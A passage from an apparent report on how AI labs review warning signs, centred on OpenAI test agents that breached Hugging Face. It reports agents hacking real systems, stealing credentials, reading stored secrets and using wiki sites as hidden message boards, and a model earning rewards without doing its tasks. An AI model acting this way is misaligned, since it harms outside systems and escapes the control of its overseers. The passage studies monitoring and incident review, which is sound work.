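| Anthropic's review of training tasks | Before and during training runs | Software, human reviewers and the people who built the tasks | Keeps faulty tasks out of training until someone corrects them |
| Anthropic's published Risk Report | Every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) | Not stated | Assesses risks |

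The companies may well hold regular reviews without mentioning them. Weekly operations meetings are common at online services, and an engineer might think them too ordinary to include in a public report. But outsiders cannot tell how often a review group meets, whether junior staff attend, or whether the group can pause a test. A company could publish these facts without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

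### Weeks to connect the signs, minutes to act

The signs before the Hugging Face breach built up over six weeks, slowly enough for a weekly meeting to review them, but the breach itself was much faster. At 4:35 a.m. UTC on 11 July, an agent uploaded a file to Hugging Face, and three minutes later it obtained internal data from the company's servers. By 5:04 the agents were sharing stolen credentials. On 19 July, they read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems less than three hours after the alert that led to their discovery.

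No meeting can respond that quickly. With a daily huddle, the average wait is 12 hours. Even OpenAI's new procedure could take an hour from the first sign of danger, with 30 minutes for the alert and 30 for the decision. Of these measures, only software that blocks an action before it takes effect, which Anthropic now uses in some tests, could have stopped a three-minute step. OpenAI says it eventually wants runs to shut down automatically when severe problems occur.

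People still have to decide how to respond to many alerts, and they can get it wrong. On 27 June the monitoring tool worked, but staff let the test continue. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training tasks as false alarms, so those tasks stayed in use longer.

A regular review could catch some of these mistakes by rechecking dismissed alerts. Each week, someone who did not handle the alerts the first time could reread a sample and bring the doubtful ones to the meeting. This would have given OpenAI a second chance to stop its test before 11 July. Nobody has published a trial of the idea, and the second reader might make the same mistake as the first.

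### Hindsight and selection

The signs from May, June and July are easy to connect for anyone who knows how the Hugging Face incident ended. Staff at the time presumably also saw many odd events that led to nothing. If they had 50 unexplained reports from those six weeks, there would be 1,225 possible pairs (50 × 49 ÷ 2), and only three would link the signs that mattered.

Sorting the reports by the system involved would make the task easier. If the 50 reports were spread evenly over ten systems, each system would have ten pairs to compare, or 100 in all. The three important signs would appear in the same group. A log that names the affected system is therefore useful even if nobody yet knows what to look for.

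OpenAI is inconsistent about how clear the signs were. Its technical report says that some of them "could have" triggered an earlier response, while its blog post from the same day says "should have". OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. The estimate may be right, but OpenAI made it after studying exactly what the agents did, and a monitor may do worse on a failure nobody has seen before.

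Independent reviewers did not have the chance to check how clear the early signs were. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined the incident at OpenAI's request. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at the events from 7 to 13 July. Information about the observation in May, the alert in June and the decision to resume tests on 7 July therefore comes mostly from OpenAI.

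A fairer evaluation would give reviewers the reports from before the breach, mixed with reports from periods when nothing went wrong, without telling them the outcomes. If they stopped the test before the breach but also stopped most of the harmless tests, the review would have caught the problem only by being too cautious to use. Outsiders cannot run this evaluation because the full records are not public.

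The five incidents are also an unusual selection, because researchers can study only failures that someone has disclosed. Millions of people could see the GPT-4o problem, users complained about Claude, and Hugging Face announced its breach before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. In September, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards, after Reuters had reported on one such site. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) does not attribute the discovery to a regular review. Meta's models also hacked real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

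Public incidents can make reviews look less effective than they are, because a problem that reviewers catch early may never become public. Anthropic reports that in February 2026 its staff noticed a model in training finding ways to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly, and the company discarded three days of training to remove the behavior. It does not say whether someone raised the problem at a meeting, saw it on a chart or came across it by chance.
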